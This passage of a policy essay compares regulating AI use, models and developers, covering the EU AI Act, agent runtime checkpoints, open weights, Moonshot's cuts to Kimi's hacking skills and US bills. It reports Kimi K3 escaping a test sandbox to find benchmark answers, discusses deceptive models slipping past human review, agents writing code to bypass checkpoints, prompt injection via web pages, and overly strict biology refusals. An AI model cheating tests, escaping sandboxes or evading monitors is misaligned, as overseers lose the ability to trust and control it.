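### What the EU AI Act requires of the vendor

The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, which will apply from December 2027, follow the cycle closely but divide it between the provider and the deployer. The Act's current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text that includes the July 2026 changes.

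Article 6 exempts a system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants from their personal data is almost certainly profiling, even if, as a vendor might argue, the score only prepares the recruiter's decision. A vendor that does claim the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the product, register the system, and give the document to the authorities on request.

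Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the product's whole life. Article 16 makes the provider, in this case the vendor, responsible for it. The vendor must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended. It must also estimate how serious the risks are, including under foreseeable misuse, and add any risks that emerge from data on the tool's use. It must then adopt measures against them.

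The Act also ranks those measures. The vendor should design risks out of the product as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

These duties cover only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If a hiring firm employs too few recruiters to open the low-scored files, the vendor can warn the firm but can do little to fix the shortage.

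The vendor must also test the tool before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the tool's purpose. Article 9 sets no figures. Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and requires the vendor to declare that level in its instructions. On the National Academies' grid, this is a performance test inside a management-based rule. The vendor chooses the pass mark unless a technical standard sets it. Coglianese and Crum favour letting firms set such internal standards because firms know their products best, provided the firms have the right incentives.

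Article 14, on human oversight, is mainly a rule about design. The vendor must build the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, through features in the product, measures the vendor specifies for the customer, or both. The recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. She must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. A vendor might meet part of this requirement by showing the evidence for each score and letting the recruiter reverse a rejection on the same page.

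The article requires that a person be able to intervene, but it does not generally require anyone to check each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance against a database, where two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. EU data protection law separately restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

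The articles about paperwork are probably the most important ones for the inspector. The vendor must write technical documentation before sale, keep it up to date, and hold it for the authorities for 10 years after the product goes on the market. The tool must be able to log events automatically, and the vendor must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the vendor must hand over those logs and whatever else is needed to show that the tool complies.

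The difference between ten years and six months could matter to a rejected applicant. If she complains after a year, the authority can still find out how the vendor planned and tested the tool, but it may no longer be able to find out what the tool did with her application.

The vendor cannot write all of this alone, because it rents the language model from another company. Article 25 therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply. This partly meets the need for documents from developers implied by Selbst and Barocas's argument, but a small vendor may have little bargaining power over the agreement's terms.

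### What it requires of the firm that uses the tool

Article 26 covers deployers. The hiring firm must:

- use the tool according to the vendor's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that the data it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative, so far as it controls them;
- monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities;
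- report a serious incident immediately, to the vendor first and then to the authorities;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

A firm that uses such a system on its own workforce must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so the firm may have to report unlawful discrimination even if nobody was physically harmed.

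The duty to follow instructions means that the vendor writes part of its customer's workflow. If the instructions require recruiters to open a random sample of low-scored files each week, the firm has to arrange that, but it can decide which recruiters do the work and when. If the instructions are vague, so is the firm's duty. Article 26 does not itself give the applicant a right to appeal.

Article 27 comes closest to regulating the workflow itself. It requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe the deployer's own processes in which the system will operate, how long and how often the deployer will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if things go wrong,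 including how it will handle complaints.

This duty falls on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services, for most of the listed high-risk uses. It also falls on deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A city council that buys the screening tool must therefore write an assessment, but an ordinary private employer, such as a supermarket chain, need not, even if it uses the same tool and rejects far more people.

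Deployers that have the duty must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. They may rely on an earlier assessment for a similar case, or on one by the provider, but must update the information when it goes out of date. The July 2026 amendment also lets them refer to or reuse relevant parts of an assessment they have already made under data protection law. The official questionnaire is still a draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission plans to turn the questionnaire into an automated online tool, which will save work but may make it easier to answer without much thought.

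### When software performs the steps

Suppose the hiring firm replaces the screening tool with an AI *agent*, a system in which a language model decides what to do next and uses other software to do it. The agent reads applications, searches the personnel database, scores candidates and writes to them. It also compiles the firm's annual diversity statistics, so it is allowed to open the confidential forms on which applicants record a disability. One day it opens an applicant's form and then scores her application. The firm allowed both actions, and only their order suggests that something has gone wrong.

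Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that controls should apply to an agent's *path*, the sequence of steps it takes on a task. In their example, reading a database is harmless, but reading it and then sending an external email may be a leak. The same agent may take a different path each time it does the same task, so nobody can approve the path in advance as they could a fixed procedure. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors list an affiliation with the company Kyvvu.

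Each of the usual safeguards misses part of the problem. Written instructions make a bad sequence of actions less likely but cannot prevent it. Permissions can prevent an action, since an agent without email access cannot send email, but ordinary permissions don't depend on what the agent did earlier. Filters that check each message for personal details will miss a leak if no single message looks suspicious.

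Human approval helps, but Kaptein and colleagues treat it as one more step in the path, which can itself fail. Some agents take thousands of steps on a task, and a reviewer given a long block of text and little time may simply click "approve". A process rule for agents therefore has to specify when the agent must stop for approval and what the reviewer sees. Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, but it leaves much of this to the provider and the deployer.

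Kaptein and colleagues propose a checkpoint that evaluates each action before the agent carries it out. They write each policy as a function π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ), where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is its path so far, *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would break the policy. An ordinary permission is the special case that depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action.

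If several policies apply, the checkpoint combines them into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

With two policies that return 0.2 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. This is the probability of at least one breach only if the breaches are independent, and breaches of two policies about leaking data probably are not. This may matter little in practice, because most policies that organisations need are simple yes-or-no rules. One might block any external message from a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Another could forbid the hiring agent from scoring anyone in a task during which it has opened a disability form.

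The shared record is necessary because a breach can involve several agents. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, the two may each stay within their permissions, and only someone who can trace what both did can see the problem.

The organisation must then decide how high a score it will tolerate before it blocks an action or asks a person. A checkpoint that blocked everything would prevent every breach, but the agents would get nothing done. Kaptein and colleagues suggest the organisation set a "risk budget", a limit on the expected number of tasks that break a policy, and get as much useful work from the agents as it can within that limit.

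An inspector therefore needs more detailed records for an agent than for the original screening tool. She could learn a good deal about the tool from a list of scores and a record of who overrode them. For an agent, she needs every step in order, the data each step used, and any work the agent passed to other agents. Kaptein and colleagues would also log each proposed action, its score and the checkpoint's response. They insist that a policy always give the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation and confirm why the checkpoint let an action through.

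The checkpoint can prevent a breach only if every action has to pass through it. A firm that rents an agent from an outside service may receive only logs, which would let it discover a leak but not stop one. An agent that can write and run its own programs is a harder problem because it might write one that sends the email directly. Kaptein and colleagues leave this problem open. A firm that gives an agent that ability would have to rely on ordinary permissions to limit which databases and networks the agent's programs can reach.

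## The case for regulating the model

Workflow rules assume that somebody at the hiring firm or its vendor can notice when a model goes wrong and respond. People who want to regulate models argue that this assumption fails for the worst dangers. Developers introduce some faults during training, often unintentionally, and their customers can neither detect nor repair them. A developer that corrects such a fault before release protects everyone who builds on the model.

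### Faults that customers cannot find or repair

Suppose the language model behind the screening tool tends to fill gaps in a CV with plausible inventions. The recruiter, who sees a fluent paragraph about the candidate, could catch the inventions by reading the whole application, but the firm bought the tool so that she wouldn't have to. The vendor might learn of the problem from complaints and instruct the model to stick to the facts, but it only rents access and can't see what went wrong in training. Thousands of other companies that use the same model for contracts or medical notes would have to discover the fault separately, whereas the developer could retrain the model once.

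Human review works best on obvious mistakes. It is much weaker against a model that misleads people, because misleading output looks right. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recounts that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) and finding a benchmark's answers online. A customer who saw only the resulting score could not have known that the model had cheated.

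Hazardous knowledge raises a similar problem. If a model learned in training how to break into computers, every product built on it inherits that ability, including a hiring tool that doesn't need it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, addressed such abilities. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the order's three examples of serious risk: helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model that posed such a risk met the order's definition even if its developer added safeguards against misuse.

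The argument is strong where it applies, but it assumes that the developer or an inspector can find the fault. If nobody can tell a deceptive model from an honest one before release, the developer cannot know what to correct. A mistaken correction also spreads as widely as a good one. When Anthropic set its biology safeguards too strictly, scientists around the world who used Fable 5 got the same refusals.

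### Where to intervene

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model is neither safe nor unsafe apart from its context. Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a post on his blog, *Jural Networks*. He thinks some of their points are important and others are incorrect. He argues only that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, while other measures belong in the system or the setting where people use it. He thinks finding the best place to intervene takes skill and care, and that blanket statements excluding either kind of measure don't help.

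Even if one accepts the phishing example, changing the model might be worthwhile against other dangers, such as working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to take over a computer. Few customers need a model that writes exploits, and a developer can verify many of those who do. Victims can do little to defend themselves if the flaw is new and nobody has repaired it.

So the two sides disagree mainly about how many dangers resemble exploits rather than phishing emails. A legislator could sort the dangers by asking what honest users would lose if developers removed an ability, and whether someone other than the developer could prevent the harm later. The answers will change as models improve, as they already have for hacking.

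*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) offers a more demanding version of O'Keefe's position. Alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people want, depends heavily on context and preference. Capability control means hard limits that should hold even when someone is deliberately trying to get round them. Developers can impose such limits at three points:

- They can remove material from the training data.
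- They can alter the weights, or the model's internal representations, to suppress an ability.
- They can put guardrails around the finished model that check inputs, outputs and actions.

Each layer fails in a different way when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. A company that runs its own model, as Anthropic runs Fable, can use all three, but one that publishes its weights can rely on at most the first two.

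### Criminals, copies and open weights

When a developer releases an "open-weight" model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware. *The Open-Weight Problem* explains that the developer then loses any general way of monitoring use, since the model may be running on a stranger's machine with no logs. The developer also loses control of the safety training, because skilled users can often remove the refusals with moderate effort, and other people can then download the modified version.

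Critics of model-level rules consider this a nearly fatal problem. Copies of a model spread freely, a government cannot recall them, and a strict rule in one country won't stop a developer in another from publishing a model. A later user may also be able to remove whatever the first developer built in.

Defenders of model regulation argue that rules for deployers restrain only organisations that are willing to obey the law. A criminal who runs a model at home will not write an impact assessment, keep logs for six months or appoint a competent person to supervise. The only restraint on that model is whatever its developer did before release, so they conclude that the law has to act before then.

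The defenders are right about what has to happen before a developer publishes a model, even though the critics are right about what happens afterward. The remaining dispute is over whether the developer can build in a restraint that still works after people download the model, and how capable the model would be with that restraint.

There is also a serious argument against restricting open weights at all. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes them as the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, rather than a service a company provides on its own terms. That ownership could matter a great deal if people come to depend on AI for most of their work. The essay also acknowledges a drawback, that nobody can deny criminals access to open weights.

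### Moonshot's experiment

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is an unusually good test of built-in restraint. The company announced it in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Nobody had set out to build a hacking model, but Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws over the later stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material mixed into the general training data and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

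Moonshot removed the security material at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security material left in. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

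The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The older K3 had solved 33.3%, by Constantin's account. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

One likely reason is that the knowledge is dual-use. A programmer who understands how the Linux kernel manages memory already knows part of what an attack on it requires, and Moonshot could hardly remove that understanding from a model it wanted to sell to programmers. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* lists dual-use knowledge among the field's open problems, along with "compositional generalization", in which a model combines things it has learned separately. A developer can remove what a model has learned about attacks and still leave the knowledge of systems that attacks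 draw on.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the published model in December, and its results make the cuts look even smaller. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes trials on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. On three new ranges, Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, though neither completed the hardest range. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not need to modify or trick it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. At that price, an attacker could afford more than three attempts.

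On this evidence, the defenders are right that a restraint can survive downloading. Someone who downloads Kimi gets a model with weaker hacking ability and cannot recover the missing 9.5 points just by removing a refusal, though further training might restore them. Even with this restraint, the public can still download a very capable hacking tool, as the critics rightly point out.

The result is weaker evidence of what a stricter rule could do, because Moonshot was not trying to make the model harmless. According to Maier, it wanted to avoid releasing an open-weight model that was better at hacking than any existing model, and judged that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. A law could require much deeper cuts to hacking ability,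 or forbid publication above a certain score. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a middle option, in which more advanced models must meet stricter conditions before release.

Competition weakens voluntary restraint too. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who finds Kimi inadequate can download DeepSeek's model instead. This favors rules that bind every developer, but both companies are Chinese, and a US or EU law could not easily stop either from publishing its models.

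Regulators could do more after a model's weights are published. A model with nearly three trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) will not run on an ordinary laptop, so many users will rent it from a cloud host, which can monitor them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. American lawmakers also face constitutional problems. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing scheme include protections for speech regardless.

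Even a law that covers only closed models might give software companies time to repair flaws. AISI estimated in July that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has broadly held. Such a law would therefore delay public access to a dangerous ability by about half a year, and companies would have to work quickly to repair flaws in that time.

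### Why lawmakers count arithmetic

A law about dangerous models has to specify which models it covers, preferably before anyone trains them. Legislators can't measure danger in advance, but a developer can predict fairly well how much computation a training run will take. Engineers often estimate it with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, *C* is about 1.02 × 10^26, just above the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as Kimi K3, *N* includes only the parameters used for each token.

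Lawmakers adopted computation as a stand-in for danger because capabilities tend to rise with it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that computation is also easy to measure and verify, and harder to manipulate than the size of a model or its dataset. A developer can therefore tell early on whether a law will apply, which would not be possible with a definition based on test results, since nobody knows the results until the model exists.

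The weakness of a compute threshold is that it uses training computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. If engineers find more efficient training methods, a model below the threshold may be as capable as older models above it. Developers may also plan their training to stay just under the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in *AI safety is not a model property* that policymakers had no meaningful basis for picking a threshold.

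Legislators struggled with this when drafting SB 1047. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it used enough computation that it could reasonably be expected to match what such a model could do in 2024. The second condition would have covered newer models that needed less computation to reach the same capabilities. After protests that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that condition with the $100 million cost minimum and required a model to meet both conditions.

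The change had little immediate effect, because a run of that size already cost more than $100 million. But as computing became cheaper, models well above 10^26 operations could have fallen below the dollar threshold and out of the law. A state agency could have adjusted the operations threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the dollar figure. The final version therefore avoided burdening cheap models, at the risk of missing dangerous ones that the May version was meant to catch.

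Reasoning models caused a different problem. They work through a question at length before answering, so part of their performance comes from computation they do while running, which a training threshold does not count. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller and much cheaper version of its o1 reasoning model that came close to the full o1 on competition mathematics. A regulator who ranked the two by size or cost would have greatly underestimated o1-mini's mathematical ability.

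Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same difficulty in a more dangerous field. By Maier's account, it is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, yet it scored 81% on the hacking test, compared with 33% for K3. A threshold that counted only the initial training would have treated the two models alike. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for further training of a covered model, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Moonshot has not published how much computation it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether K3.1 Pro would have crossed it.

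### A rough filter

Defenders of thresholds can admit all this and reply that a threshold only needs to select which models deserve a closer look. Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to report to the government. If a harmless model crossed it, the report was a small burden for a company that could afford such a training run. Officials could then ask about the model's actual abilities.

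That is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch safe models. It does much less about the dangerous models that a threshold misses, because no official looks at them. Regulators should therefore set the threshold low, and they need another way to cover models that fall below it.

The EU AI Act does both. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission may change the threshold as technology develops. In the final SB 1047, by contrast, a new model had to meet both tests, and a model that met them was subject to a safety plan and a duty of care rather than just an examination. The more a law requires of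 every model above a threshold, the harder it is to defend a badly chosen threshold as just a filter.

### The European duties

The AI Act calls the models in this top category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. Preventing theft matters because stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones.

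These duties come on top of the baseline duties for general-purpose models, such as writing technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on the model. The vendor of the screening tool would rely on that information to meet its own obligations. The Act relaxes some documentation rules for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk.

The Act leaves the provider to work out how much to reduce each risk. It does not set a maximum score for hacking or require providers to show how the network reaches its answers. A European regulator faced with Moonshot's figures would have to decide for itself whether a fall from 90.5% to 81% was enough mitigation. Moonshot at least measured the difference. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked to report the same comparison, which would be a sensible use of the duty to evaluate.

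Under the timetable that legislators adopted in 2024, the duties applied from August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026.

### A voluntary system in Washington, and a forced withdrawal

The United States took a less orderly approach. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could access the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and which disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order laid the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* questioned how well the framework would work if it depended entirely on companies volunteering their models.

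On 12 June, a week after Olaizola Rosenblat's article, the Commerce Department showed that the government could compel a company by using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

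The way Anthropic's models returned in July complicates the case for regulating models. The government had acted against a model because of what it could do, but it accepted a new classifier in the system around the model and didn't require Anthropic to remove any knowledge from the weights. The government could act only because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled. An order to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro would not affect the copies that people have already downloaded.

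Another weakness of the arrangement is its secrecy. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected early on that the June order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability in the courts. In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner pointed out that the public did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers who haven't seen the framework cannot design models to meet its standard, and outsiders cannot judge whether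 officials apply it fairly.

### The Senate draft

A bill under negotiation in the Senate would give this power a statutory basis. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, revealed the talks on 11 September, based partly on information from Senate aides. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

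The negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Like SB 1047, this would combine a power over the model with a demand for evidence about the developer's procedures. The right to go to court is probably the largest improvement on the June arrangement, because a judge could ask officials to justify decisions they do not currently have to explain in public.

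The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests or how much power the government should have. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could displace California's SB 53 and leave no state rule to cover gaps in the federal bill.

The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

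## The case for regulating the company that builds the model

Rules on a model usually take effect when the developer releases it, and rules on its use take effect later, when the first customer starts using it. A developer can do serious harm before either date. For frontier AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company itself continuously, even when it has no new product to sell.

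The $1 billion trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute counts both past and planned spending on AI research. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on computing. In July 2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were building frontier systems. Officials can keep track of that many companies. The companies also change much more slowly than their models do, which is one reason they prefer this trigger to a compute threshold.

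The proposal does not cover narrow systems that do one job, such as processing insurance claims, and its proponents accept that some uses of AI may need separate rules. The firm that screens job applicants and its software vendor would have no obligations under this statute, but the company that trained the language model behind the screening tool probably would.

### Banks and drugs

American regulators mostly approve drugs one product at a time, but they supervise many banks as whole companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how each product becomes dangerous. Once a pill has left the factory, nothing the manufacturer does is likely to make it riskier, whereas a failure elsewhere in a bank can make one of its products unsafe overnight.

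They think a widely used AI service resembles the bank's product. The service's developer can change the model or its safeguards while millions of people depend on them, and must constantly watch for new attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page to hijack an AI agent that reads it.

The comparison works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers but badly for open weights, which are much more like pills once people have downloaded them. For open weights, a rule on the company would have to apply to the decision to publish them.

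Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. A law that requires a safety report for every new model depends on that definition, which is hard to write because developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust the models they have. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in whatever it is training, storing or running, and report big decisions in between. They also warn against a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous properties, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

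### Risks that belong to no single model

Even a perfect test of a model would miss some dangers. For example, a foreign government could steal a developer's best training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. The theft wouldn't change the developer's models, so testing them wouldn't reveal the company's failure to protect its secrets. Nor would it reveal that the company had poorly vetted an employee who then sabotaged the systems it relies on for safety.

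A model can also be risky because of what the company combines it with. In another example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, a developer uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. The risk depends partly on the model and partly on the company's trading strategies, staff and other software. Or a developer might own two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. An examiner who tested the agent would find no hazardous knowledge, and the weaker model might fall below every legal threshold, but a serious risk arises if the company combines the two.

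Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* adds that competition can weaken rules on products. A developer that fears losing a commercial or geopolitical race may release an unsafe product and accept the penalties later, so the rules may fail to deter it when deterrence matters most. Leicht would rather aim policy at what goes into AI, including the companies that build it. He acknowledges that this approach would allow some scams, lost jobs and crimes that stricter rules on products might have prevented. A rejected job applicant might reasonably object to that tradeoff.

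### The developer's own workflow

Guarding secrets, vetting staff and deciding what a model may do on the company's network are steps in an organisation's work, so a rule about them is a workflow rule. It applies to the developer instead of a hospital or hiring firm that uses the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list possible duties without endorsing any. A light law might only require a company to disclose its riskiest activities. A heavier one might require a written plan for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The heaviest would treat AI laboratories like nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection. Much of this is again management-based regulation, but an AI developer would have to plan for everything it does, not just for one product as the vendor of the screening tool does.

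Ball and Ramakrishnan also partly agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety often depends less on a model than on the system around it. The two pairs differ on who should carry the duty, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would place it on the developer. For the most widely used AI services, the developer builds and controls much of that system, as Anthropic does with the classifiers on Fable.

### What California, New York and Congress have done

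Legislators have adopted much of this approach, but in versions of the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, all start with models trained using more than 10^26 operations and then sort their developers by a financial measure.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal) |
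|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same two tests, after amendments | The same model test; fuller duties for companies with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and revenue above $50 million |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Framework, model reports and 72-hour incident reports, plus a yearly outside audit |
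| **Attaches to** | Both: a model brings the company in, and most duties govern the company's conduct | Both, in the same way | Both, with an emergency power over individual models |
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Introduced in July 2026; not law |

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes furthest. A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Neither party could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would also have to send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, including models that customers never see. It would do this every three months unless it agreed to another schedule.

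A third tier covers companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months. The verifier would check whether the company had kept its promises, as an auditor does, and also judge whether those promises were good enough.

The bill's emergency power is the part that most resembles model-level regulation. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have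 to justify the order. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, though they might still use export controls on some other ground. This procedure is much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. States could still regulate deployers, for example by requiring the hiring firm to let rejected applicants appeal.

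The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session on it in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One measure in that article would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, which sounds like the FRONTIER Act, but LegiScan's record in early September showed nothing after the referral. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

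### Assessors inside the company

Voluntary arrangements have moved faster than the bill. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, citing the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

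That exception can cover a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question about the company that testing one model could not answer. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

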